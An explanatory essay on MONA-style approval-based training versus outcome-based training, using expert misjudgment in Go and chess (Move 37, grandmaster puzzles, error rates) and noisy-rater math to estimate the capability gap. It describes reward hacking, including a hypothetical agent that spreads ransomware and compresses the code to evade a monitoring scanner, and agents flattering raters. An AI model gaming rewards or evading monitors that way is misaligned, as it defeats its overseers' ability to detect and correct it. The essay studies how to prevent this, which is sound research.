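# What expert misjudgment in Go and chess says about rating AI actions in open-ended tasks

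## Approval-based and outcome-based training, and why Go and chess are cited

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by rewarding its actions. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The usual aim, as *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts it, is the highest expected cumulative reward, which is the total over a whole run of actions rather than the reward for the next action alone.

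Most of the difficulty comes from the reward being cumulative. A chess player may give up a bishop for an attack that wins twenty moves later. The sacrifice brings no immediate benefit, so training has to give it credit for the later win. Many methods do this with a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given position. Game programs had something similar before they could learn. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) describes the classic chess program as a search that looks ahead plus an evaluation function that gives each position a score. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, a neural network learned to score positions by training on games the program played against itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that score estimated the probability of winning.

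A training signal can come from expert approval or from outcomes, and backgammon is an early example of both. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (2025) recounts that the researcher Gerald Tesauro first trained an evaluation function on human experts' rankings of moves, so a move counted as good if experts thought it was. He later let the program learn from self-play, where a move counted as good if it tended to lead to wins.

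The same choice between two kinds of training comes up for almost any task an AI agent might do. *Approval-based training* rewards each action by how good a rater expects it to be, before anyone knows its results. The rater may be a person, a team or another AI model. *Outcome-based training* rewards actions by their measured results. The most fully developed approval-based method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *MONA* (2025).

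### One task, rated both ways

Suppose an agent that controls a web browser has to book a restaurant table for six on Friday evening. Under outcome-based training, the agent clicks and types until it stops, and a script checks whether a confirmation has arrived. If it has, every step in the run gets some credit, including the useless ones, but over many runs the steps that help receive more credit on average. Under approval-based training, a rater scores each click on whether it is a sensible next step towards a booking, regardless of whether the booking goes through.

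Raters make mistakes. Rohin Shah discussed the restaurant case in the comments on *MONA*, his post with Farquhar and Lindner about the method. An inattentive rater might approve a click on "Menu". But the rater sees the history of the run, so they would probably approve going back next, and then clicking "Book". Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The script makes a different kind of mistake. If it only looks for a confirmation email, it will reward an agent that booked the wrong evening.

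For short exchanges, the two kinds of training hardly differ in practice. David Lindner, another co-author, told Filan (2025) in an interview that standard chatbot training on human ratings is in a sense already MONA, because it usually optimizes a single response. The difference appears when an agent does long tasks. In Lindner's example of a research task, a developer can let the agent work for a day and score the final result, or let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good. Developers of language-model agents commonly reward final outcomes and individual steps, according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026).

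### The MONA rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for an agent that, in each situation *s*, takes the action *a* with the highest value of

immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future reward E[*v*(*s′*)].

Here *s′* is the situation that comes next, and *v*(*s′*) is the sum of all the rewards the agent will collect from there on, with later ones usually discounted. MONA keeps the first term and replaces the second:

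immediate reward *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + approval *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Approval is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. In a long task, the immediate reward is often zero until the end, so nearly all the guidance along the way comes from the second term. Under the ordinary rule, that guidance reflects what happened after similar actions in training, whereas under MONA it reflects what the rater expects to happen. The method is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" because the optimization ignores later rewards while the rater considers the action's future effects.

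Farquhar and colleagues insist in their post that approval must not depend on the real consequences of the action. Producing the approval score can take any amount of work, and they mention forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research into a single action. The agent may also explain itself first. The restriction matters because approval can otherwise turn into outcome reward. If the approval score equals the true expected future reward, the two rules above are the same, as Filan pointed out to Lindner. The paper accordingly ranks several designs by how much the real outcome affects the score. At the cautious end, the rater asks whether the action would help the rater finish the task personally. In a less restrictive design, which the authors expect to be right in many cases, the rater predicts how useful the action will be if the agent itself carries on. At the far end, the rater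 plays out the whole task in the real world and scores what happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA discards information about results to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by behavior the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues are most concerned with hacks that need several steps, where an early action brings no reward itself but makes a later one possible. In their hypothetical example, an agent that has to earn money through a computer discovers that it can send out ransomware. The developers scan outgoing code and penalize what they catch. Under outcome-based training, the agent may then learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, because the compression step gets credit for the later profit. Under MONA, that step is rewarded only if a rater thinks it is a good idea, and a rater has no reason to think so, even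 one who has never considered this trick.

Under MONA, the agent has no incentive to learn multi-step plans that the rater cannot follow. The MONA paper formalizes that claim and tests it in small experiments. It also describes the strategies that human experts understand as the area lit by a spotlight. MONA tries to keep the agent within that area, while other research tries to widen it.

If no credit flows back from results, the agent will not learn bad plans that nobody understands, but it will not learn excellent ones that nobody understands either. The MONA paper accepts this tradeoff for AI systems with strongly superhuman abilities. In 2025 it advised against using the method on the systems of the day, on the grounds that developers could still detect and patch their mistakes. The method also leaves some bad incentives in place, since an agent can still do whatever makes a single step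 look good, including flattery.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in 2014, about a decade before it got its name, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The agent in the essay estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a later, more formal version, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent maximizes how good its operator would consider an action "upon reflection".

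Christiano saw the drawback at once and illustrated it with chess, where an optimal agent should make good moves rather than moves Hugh believes are good. The quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able. His essay's proposed solutions are still the main ones. Hugh can think about a move for far longer than a player could. He can rate small decisions inside the program, such as which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. He can also use assistants and computers, and one approval-directed system can help oversee the next. Christiano also listed "the benefit of hindsight" among Hugh's resources, which MONA later ruled out, at least where hindsight means observing the action's actual results.

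In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano illustrated the same dilemma with a particle accelerator instead of a board game. An AI proposes a design for the accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

Related work used the name "process supervision". In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on the process with feedback on the outcome for math problems. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on every reasoning step beat feedback on the final result alone, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarizes. That finding is weaker support for MONA than it may seem, because a competent reader can check a step in a mathematical argument on the spot, which is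 seldom true of a step in a business plan. Lindner says that people now mostly use "process supervision" for training that rewards individual steps but still optimizes their sum, so earlier steps still get credit for later rewards.

The use of Go as evidence against the idea also predates MONA. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examined essentially the same proposal and thought it would make advanced systems much less capable, possibly unable to do anything significant. One reason was that such an AI would not take good actions whose rationale people cannot follow, and Byrnes gave a move by AlphaGo as an example.

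### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, surprised the experts who were watching and has since become the standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed.

The argument from Move 37 is that an AI that learns only from what raters approve in advance should end up well below one that learns from results, in Go and presumably elsewhere. Top players did not see how good the move was when they first looked at it. If they had been the raters, they would have given it little approval, and a program that learned only from approval would not have learned to play it. Moves of this kind are part of what makes the best programs better than people.

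The MONA paper says, in discussing the costs of its method, that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA because the foresight behind it surprised humans. People who cite this remark tend to leave out an earlier one, which attributes the move's quality to the fact that the reward in Go is perfectly specified: the designers wanted the system to win, and they measured whether it won. When the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a good one that no human had found, or a bad one in a situation where the score is no longer a reliable measure of quality. The second explanation is ruled out in Go but not in many other tasks, and according to the paper, people may not always be able to tell which explanation is correct.

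The first remark may also be too strong. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was a good example, since strong players took the move seriously once it was played. Lindner largely conceded the point and said it sounded plausible that a program could have learned the move if a team of experts had debated it. Lindner still expected approval-based training to miss some exceptionally good moves, but thought a program could become significantly superhuman on approval alone, because judging a move is easier than inventing one. Lindner sees the same thing in research, where supervisors often recognize a student's proposal as excellent even though they could not have come up with it. This estimate is not based on an experiment, and Lindner called the question of how far such systems could go "super hard".

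### The gap and its two parts

The argument depends on comparing two agents that start out the same and get the same amount of training, one on approval and the other on outcomes. *The gap* is the true value the outcome-trained agent achieves minus the true value the approval-trained agent achieves. True value means what people want from the task, which may differ from what anybody measures.

Now compare each agent with the best attainable result. The *approval shortfall* is the distance by which the approval-trained agent falls below it, and the *outcome shortfall* is the same distance for the outcome-trained agent. The best attainable result cancels out, which leaves

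gap = approval shortfall − outcome shortfall.

The gap can be negative. In one of MONA's coding experiments, the approval-trained agent did worse on the measured reward but better on held-out tests of whether the code worked. The paper's claim that MONA will achieve less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition" is about measured reward, not the gap. The two are easy to confuse in Go, where measured reward and true value coincide.

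Expert misjudgment is evidence only about the approval shortfall. If strong players undervalue a strong move, that is a reason to think training on their ratings would lose something, though a wrong score does harm only when it changes which action is rated highest. The misjudgment is not evidence about how well an outcome-trained agent would do, since that agent's training doesn't use the ratings. The evidence also depends on already having a reliable outcome signal. People know that experts misjudged certain moves because they trust the programs that chose them, and they trust the programs because the programs win games that everyone agrees how to score.

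In Go and chess the outcome shortfall is close to zero, at least against ordinary strong opposition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that started from only the rules, lost none of its 100 games against the leading chess program, Stockfish. Some shortfall remains, however. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-type agents on Connect Four, which computers can solve exactly, and compared their moves with the solution. The standard agent chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. Some of these counted as mistakes only because they delayed a win and the solver ranks faster wins higher, but the agent also gave up winning positions.

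Even a superhuman Go program can play badly against an opponent trained to exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of defense, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

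These failures occur because the programs have not fully learned the right target. None of the results suggests that winning was the wrong thing to reward. Outside games, the target itself can be wrong, because developers often have to reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as passing tests in place of correct software. An agent can learn a proxy very well and still fall far short of the intended outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect the mismatch between the proxy and the intended outcome to show up more as optimization improves.

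For Go and chess, the second term is close to zero, so the gap is roughly the approval shortfall. In other tasks, that term has to be included. Suppose the best attainable result is 100. In a task like Go, outcome-based training reaches 98 and approval-based training reaches 70, so the gap is 30 − 2 = 28. In a second task, approval-based training again reaches 70, but the measured outcome is a poor proxy and training on it reaches only 60. The gap is now 30 − 40 = −10, so approval-based training has the advantage even though the raters' judgment is no better than in the first task.

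This gives a rule for applying evidence from games to a task that lacks some feature of board games. Evidence from games understates the gap in that task if the feature's absence enlarges only the approval shortfall, and overstates it if the absence enlarges only the outcome shortfall. Some missing features will enlarge both. The direction then depends on which shortfall grows more, and expert misjudgment of Go moves can't show which one does.

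## How badly experts misjudge strong moves in Go and chess

The approval shortfall in Go depends on how often strong players underrate strong moves, and by how much. A player who misses the best move may not have thought of it, or may have considered it and wrongly preferred another. Only the second mistake matters for a rater, because the AI has already proposed the move. Most measurements from games are easy to misread because they count the moves people chose, which doesn't separate the two mistakes.

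### First reactions to Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee Sedol. Towards the end of the first hour, it moved away from a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played in a mostly empty area on the right, close to a single white stone. Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, farther out than usual.

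One of the two English-language commentators called move 37 very surprising, and the other said it had looked like a mistake. A Go player who watched the broadcast gives more detail in a LessWrong discussion, *what was so great about move 37*. Michael Redmond, the professional on the commentary team, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently thinking somebody had entered the move wrongly. By this viewer's account, the commentators suspected a misclick, then said they did not understand the move, then called it a known bad idea, and eventually changed their minds.

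Others were slower to condemn it. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the black stones already on the board. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before replying, which suggests he did not consider the move foolish. Some hearsay points the other way. A poster in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had read that one of AlphaGo's moves that day made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh, but did not identify the move.

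After the match, Google reported that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37. Fan said on Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would have chosen it. Both statements are about what a human would play, not how a professional would have rated the move after seeing it. Google also gave the figure of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match, so a person can still find a move that improbable.

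Filan's doubts about Move 37 as an example come from video of the match. Lee did not react as if the program had given him an easy game. The commentators seemed to follow the idea once they saw it, though they did not see why it should be the best move. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would have rated the move low, but that a top professional of the time might have rated it high. Filan's account differs from the viewer's mainly about the first minute or two. A rater who had to score Move 37 immediately might well have rejected it, but a top professional with fifteen minutes to think might have accepted it.

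Rejecting Move 37 would have been a serious error only if it was much better than the alternatives, and later analysis suggests that it was not. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, an engine (a program that plays or evaluates positions), would have played the same move after one other exchange. KataGo's main developer, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, says that newer engines barely change their evaluation of the game over Move 37 and the next few moves, and that Black had other moves about as good. A professional who preferred one of those would have lost almost nothing.

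According to the developer, a good player can easily see the likely follow-ups to the move but will find it hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before doing any search, so even for the engine it is more a matter of intuition than calculation. The developer doubts that anyone could usefully put the reasons for the move into words. If that is right, asking the program to justify such a move would do little to change a skeptical rater's mind.

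### Openings that professionals had rejected

Filan thinks openings are better evidence of expert error. Go players study standard opening sequences, and over many years professionals had decided which moves in them were good and which were bad. Unlike the 1 in 10,000 figure, these judgments were ratings, because players had examined and discussed particular moves before rejecting them. Then engines began playing some of the rejected moves successfully, and professionals changed their minds.

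KataGo's developer agrees that the popularity of many opening patterns has changed a lot. Master, a later version of AlphaGo, won 60 games against human players without a loss. By modern engines' estimates, many of those games were already going very badly for the human by the end of the opening.

*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, describes two early moves that broke with convention. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, where a professional would first have extended a position at the bottom. Move 15 was a small probing move that players usually save for much later and never make without that extension. Kierulf thought Move 37 helped make the whole arrangement work.

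Redmond said something similar after the game. The Future of Life Institute reported he was impressed that the program played dangerous-looking moves and "then actually made them work". A risky move can be good for a player who will find the right follow-up and bad for one who will not, so an expert who rates it low has not necessarily misjudged it. Under MONA's most cautious rule, raters score an action by whether it would help them personally. A professional following that rule might have been right to give AlphaGo's move 13 a low score, though the program would still have lost a good move.

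Professionals became more careful once they had seen the program play. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan comments on a game the program played against itself. He writes that one of Black's early moves would strike professionals as soft, and he assures readers that another move is not a misprint. He also asked Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang about an unusual exchange near the start. Their verdict was cautious but favorable: they told him it was strange but lost nothing. Judging an exchange like this is much closer to a rater's job than predicting what a human would play.

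Filan describes how people come to see that a rejected opening move is playable. At first the move looks bad because the opponent seems to have a strong reply. The engine answers that reply with a move nobody expected, the same thing happens twice more, and the reply no longer looks so strong. Looking ten moves ahead is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts about 200 moves.

A rater in approval-based training could correct many of these mistakes by following a line for ten moves before scoring it, but looking ahead helps most when a stronger player supplies the moves. In Filan's example, the unexpected replies come from the engine. Professionals had read out opening sequences for generations, and they kept reaching the wrong verdict because they considered the wrong replies.

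People can also change their opinion without understanding their mistake. One amateur in the LessWrong discussion says that whole variations disappeared from play at that level because players had heard they were bad, even though those players lacked the skill to see why. An amateur asked to rate those variations today would agree with the engines, but only because of hearsay.

Professionals seem to have revised broader habits as well. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyzes strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many groups and areas are unsettled and the fate of each depends on the others. It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, when programs with a new kind of search were improving, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. One explanation is that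 earlier professionals simplified positions too soon. However, the measure describes style and is largely independent of who is ahead, so the rise does not prove that the older style was worse.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in chess, described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tested whether four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles could learn them.

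The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines from its search. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two, and called each pattern a concept. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it improved a weaker version of the network, and if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. They then collected positions in which one of these concepts explained AlphaZero's choice and used them as puzzles.

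Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
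| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players matched AlphaZero on 25% of the puzzles (13 of 52) before studying its moves and on 47% afterwards. The first figure is strikingly low for grandmasters, but they would presumably agree with AlphaZero much more often in ordinary positions. The researchers drew their material from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. They kept only concepts that a weaker network had not already learned, which removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest.

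The scores also don't measure how much worse each wrong answer was than the best move. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first. Black attacks it with a pawn and the bishop retreats to e3, so the position is the same as the grandmaster's except that the black pawn has advanced. The pawn's advance weakens the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had found the right square for the bishop but missed the detour through g5, which only pays off several moves later.

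The mistake is larger in another example. White's queen and rook are aimed at an exposed black king, and Schut and colleagues expect that most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, so a rater who preferred the attack would reward a move that gives up that advantage.

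The grandmasters' comments give some idea of how they would have rated the moves they missed. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they described ideas as "clever" and "very nice", but also as "not natural" and hard to spot. So grandmasters can apparently recognize good moves that they fail to find. But they had AlphaZero's continuation in front of them and presumably knew that a stronger player had chosen it. They might have rated the move lower if they had seen it unlabeled and without the continuation, next to their own choice.

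Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the players may just have learned to expect counterintuitive answers. If the improvement is real, even world champions can become better judges after seeing a few examples. But those examples came from a program that had learned from the results of games, and raters who had only an approval-trained program to learn from would not have examples from such a source.

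### Error rates in professional Go

To find out how common mistakes are in ordinary play, Cerioli and colleagues compared 200 professional games played since 2016 with 200 games from computer Go tournaments. They used KataGo to evaluate the positions and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's choice.

In the first result, the engines appeared to make 0.210 errors per move and the professionals only 0.050, which looked absurd. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to how engines play once a game is effectively over. An engine that is far ahead maximizes its chance of winning, so it gives away points to make its position safer. An engine that is far behind often plays on where a human would resign, and tries hopeless invasions.

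The researchers therefore cut each game off as soon as either player's estimated chance of winning rose above 90%. In the remaining contested positions, the engines' rate fell to 0.021 errors per move, or about one clear error in 48 moves. The professionals' rate was 0.044, or about one in 23.

The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% around move 180. Positions become more complicated as the game goes on, but players also get tired and run out of time. A rater who could study each position at leisure would avoid some of those errors.

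The tournament engines ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so the comparison is not between people and the best programs. The engines' games also became one-sided sooner, so more of their counted moves come from the early stages, when professionals make few errors too. This can't explain the whole difference, because the engines' error rate stayed low later in the game. The professionals had also trained with AI. Earlier players, who lacked this training, would be a better model of raters in a field where no superhuman program exists yet, and they may well have made more errors.

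The three-point threshold probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the near absence of opening errors and the story that opening theory was overturned. Cerioli and colleagues mention that engines can turn an opening lead of 1.5 to 2 points into a decisive advantage. A professional could misjudge an opening move by that much without it being counted as an error.

Professionals also made all these errors while choosing moves rather than rating them. A professional shown KataGo's preferred move might often have recognized it as better, in which case the rate for a rater would be below 0.044. The rate could also be higher, because a program in training tries many odd moves, most of them bad, and a rater has to tell the good ones from the rest. Professionals get little practice at that, because they and their opponents rarely play such moves.

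A direct test would ask professionals to rank unlabeled moves before seeing how play continues. The moves would include an engine's choice, some natural alternatives and a few that are both strange and bad. Neither Schut and colleagues nor Cerioli and colleagues ran such a test.

### Which moves people remember

Lists of famous moves are a poor guide to how often experts misjudge strong moves, because the moves were chosen partly for being hard to see. AlphaGo's Move 37 is famous because it surprised people. AlphaGo also played many strong moves that any professional would have expected, and these are seldom discussed. Chess writers, by convention, reserve the double exclamation mark for moves that are both strong and hard to find.

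People also tend to forget the cases in which experts were right. Filan points out that modern engines rate Move 37 as good, but not every strange move AlphaGo made. Professionals had good reason to distrust the moves that engines rate as bad. The famous examples include only moves that professionals were wrong to distrust, so to learn how reliable their distrust is, one would have to count how many of all the moves they found strange were good.

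Some errors are too small for anyone to notice. KataGo's developer says that engines commonly suggest moves that professionals might not consider and that are very slightly better on average. The developer has also never heard of a human outplaying a top engine by gradually accumulating small long-term advantages. Much of the engines' superiority therefore seems to come from many small differences in judgment, which a few spectacular moves do not represent well.

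### Engines as judges

The usual evidence that an expert erred is an engine's evaluation, but engines also make mistakes. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo may favor programs that, like it, use a neural network to guide a search, although KataGo was not among the engines they evaluated. They also note that certain configurations of stones systematically mislead neural networks. The opponents trained to beat KataGo exploited this weakness. The chess study used AlphaZero as the source of both the puzzles and their answers.

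According to KataGo's developer, professionals occasionally calculate better than the top engines in sharp tactical fights, where one precise sequence decides the result. AlphaGo, for example, mishandled Lee Sedol's move 78. Some of the errors that KataGo attributes to professionals in complicated fights may therefore be mistakes in KataGo's evaluation.

Computers have solved chess positions with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in endgame tables, which show with certainty whether a move gives away a win or a draw. Error rates measured against these tables do not depend on an engine's evaluation, but they cover only the final stage of a game. They do not cover openings or slow regroupings with most of the pieces still on the board. Full-sized Go has no comparable tables.

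KataGo's developer thinks Go engines are strongest at slow, positional judgment and weakest at deep tactical calculation. Engine evidence that professionals undervalued an opening is therefore more reliable than engine evidence that one of them blundered in a complicated fight.

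## How rating errors turn into weaker play

Professional Go players make about one clear error every 23 moves in contested positions, but that figure does not measure how much weaker a program trained on their ratings would play. A rating error does harm only if it changes which action gets the highest score, and the amount of harm depends on how much worse that action is than the one it replaced.

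### Two actions and a noisy rater

Suppose an agent chooses between two moves whose chances of winning differ by *D*. The rater scores each move at its true chance of winning plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Training on these scores teaches the agent to play whichever move scored higher.

The difference between the two errors is also normal, with standard deviation *s*√2. The agent plays the worse move when that difference is larger than *D* and favors the worse move, which happens with probability

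Φ(−*D* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wrong choice costs *D*, so the expected cost is *D* times this probability. If the rater's typical error is ten percentage points (*s* = 0.10), the results are:

| True difference *D* | Wrong choices | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44% | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 24% | 0.024 |
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.005 |

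The rater does little better than chance in the first row but loses less than half as much as in the second. When the difference is large, each mistake loses a lot, but mistakes are rare. The expected loss is greatest when *D* is about the same size as *s*, and it never exceeds about a quarter of *s*.

Move 37, which had alternatives about as good, belongs near the top of this table.

Two kinds of error are less harmful than the formula implies. If the rater is too pessimistic about a position and marks every move down equally, the ranking stays correct. Errors that vary randomly from one rating to the next tend to average out, because the agent meets similar situations repeatedly in training. The *s* that matters is the error that stays the same each time, such as an error caused by a settled belief that a certain opening is bad.

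### More candidates, more overrated ones

A chess position has about 30 legal moves. Suppose one is best and the other 29 are each worse by 0.10, with the same rater as before. The agent now chooses wrongly 82% of the time instead of 24%, and the expected loss rises from 0.024 to 0.082. This happens even though the rater is just as accurate, because with 29 inferior moves there is a good chance that the rater greatly overrates at least one, and training leads the agent to choose it.

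With enough candidates, even very bad actions get chosen. A rater comparing the best action with one that is worse by 0.30 would prefer the worse one only 2% of the time. But among 1,000 such actions, the largest overestimate averages about 0.32, so the most overrated one will on average score slightly higher than the best action. An agent that searches more widely can therefore do worse.

Both examples are deliberately unfavorable. In most chess positions, many legal moves are far too bad to be chosen by mistake. A rater's errors on similar moves are also correlated, so there are fewer independent chances for a large error. But an agent that writes code or emails has vastly more possible actions than a chess player.

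Outcome-trained agents also have errors in their value estimates and favor actions they overrate. But when such an agent plays an overrated move, it loses games, and training lowers the estimate. Under approval-based training, the move keeps its high score however badly it turns out, unless the rater has some other reason to reconsider.

A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues raised this worry, asking whether the agent would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that he saw no reason to expect this from a system weaker than a human. Another commenter thought it was clearly easier to fool a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. That is a fair point when a person judges the outcome, but it does not apply to chess, where the rules determine whether a position is checkmate.

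### How an agent can play better than its rater

An agent can play better than its rater despite rating errors. The MONA paper's appendix proves two theorems about this, both for an agent that optimizes its objective perfectly.

The first theorem concerns an ideal rater. Let *v*\*(*s′*) be the value of the next situation *s′* if the agent plays optimally from there on, and let approval equal its expected value:

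*r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*) = E[*v*\*(*s′*)].

MONA then chooses the action that maximizes *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + E[*v*\*(*s′*)]. This satisfies the Bellman optimality condition, so the agent plays optimally. It only needs to look one step ahead because the rater's score already accounts for everything relevant about the future. Farquhar and colleagues call the result an "existence proof", but no human Go player could supply such scores.

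The second theorem replaces optimal play with the play of an expert. Write π for the expert's way of playing, and *v*_π(*s′*) for the expected total reward if the expert takes over in situation *s′*. If approval equals E[*v*_π(*s′*)], then in every situation

*V*_MONA(*s*) ≥ *V*_π(*s*).

In other words, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and possibly better.

The proof compares the agent with the expert one move at a time. Suppose the agent makes a single move and the expert finishes the game. The agent can pick the move the expert would have made, so the best-rated move must be at least as good. By the same reasoning, letting the agent make the next move too is at least as good as handing over to the expert after the first. Repeating the argument until the end of the game proves the theorem.

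For example, an expert might habitually play a move that gives a 50% chance of winning, when another move would give 55% even if the same expert played the rest of the game. An agent trained on the expert's ratings plays the second move. If it finds similar improvements later in the game, it will win more than 55% of the time. Every turn, the agent benefits from a comparison of all the moves, while the expert considers only a few. This formalizes Lindner's view that judging a move is easier than inventing one.

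The theorem also shows that such an agent will miss strong moves that the expert couldn't follow up well. For example, a sacrifice might win 90% of the time with perfect follow-up but only 30% of the time if the expert plays the rest of the game. Its approval would be 0.30, so the agent would not learn to play it, even if it could have found the follow-up. That rating would be correct, because approval measures the chance of winning when the expert finishes the game.

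Programs like AlphaZero get past this limit by repeating the improvement. Each better player's results provide new value estimates, which produce a still better player. A fixed expert rater allows only one round of this. For a second round, the rater would need to know how well the improved agent does from each position. The easiest way to find out is to watch the agent's results, which MONA does not allow.

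Even the single-round guarantee assumes that raters know their own real chance of winning from every position the agent might reach, allowing for the mistakes they would make. Overconfident players do not know this, and few players would know it for the strange positions that a program in training produces. The guarantee also concerns measured reward, so outside games it applies to true value only to the extent that measured reward reflects true value.

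A short calculation shows how quickly the guarantee weakens if the ratings are only approximately right. Suppose every score is within ε of the correct value. In the worst case, the rater underrates the expert's move by ε and overrates another by ε, so the agent gives up 2ε by switching. Over *T* moves, the guarantee becomes

*V*_MONA ≥ *V*_π − 2ε*T*.

A Go player makes about 100 moves in a game. If the rating of each move can be off by up to one percentage point, the agent's chance of winning could in theory fall short of the expert's by 200 percentage points, which is no guarantee. Actual losses should be far smaller, because the errors will not all favor worse moves, and even noisy approval could produce good behavior in the MONA paper's gridworld. Experiments are needed to measure how much smaller the losses are.

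### Chess and Go without looking ahead

Some chess programs choose moves in almost exactly the way the theorems describe. An AlphaZero-type program has a network that outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an evaluation of the position (the value). Normally, a search uses both to explore future positions. Without the search, the program can play the move with the highest probability, or it can evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best one. The second method is MONA's rule with the network as the rater.

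*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods in a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The numbers are Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%.

| Program | Most probable move | Best next position | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
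| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing moves by evaluation is 215 points stronger than choosing the policy's most probable move in one program, and 126 points stronger in the other. The policy is trained to imitate the search's choices, so this result fits the second theorem's claim that one step of comparison is better than imitation.

In the right-hand column, choosing moves by evaluation alone is 440 to 478 points weaker than playing with search, which corresponds to an expected score of 6% or 7% against the full program. The value network learned from games that the program played with search, so it estimates the chances of a player who searches. If those estimates were exact, choosing by evaluation should be at least as strong as searching. Most of the loss therefore presumably comes from errors in the evaluations, although the tournament's search settings may have differed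 from those used in training.

Ruoss and colleagues found a similar loss with a different teacher. They trained a network on 15.3 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, which had 50 milliseconds for each. The network then played whichever move it rated highest. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, close to Stockfish's 99.8%, but its tournament rating was 2299, compared with Stockfish's 2711.

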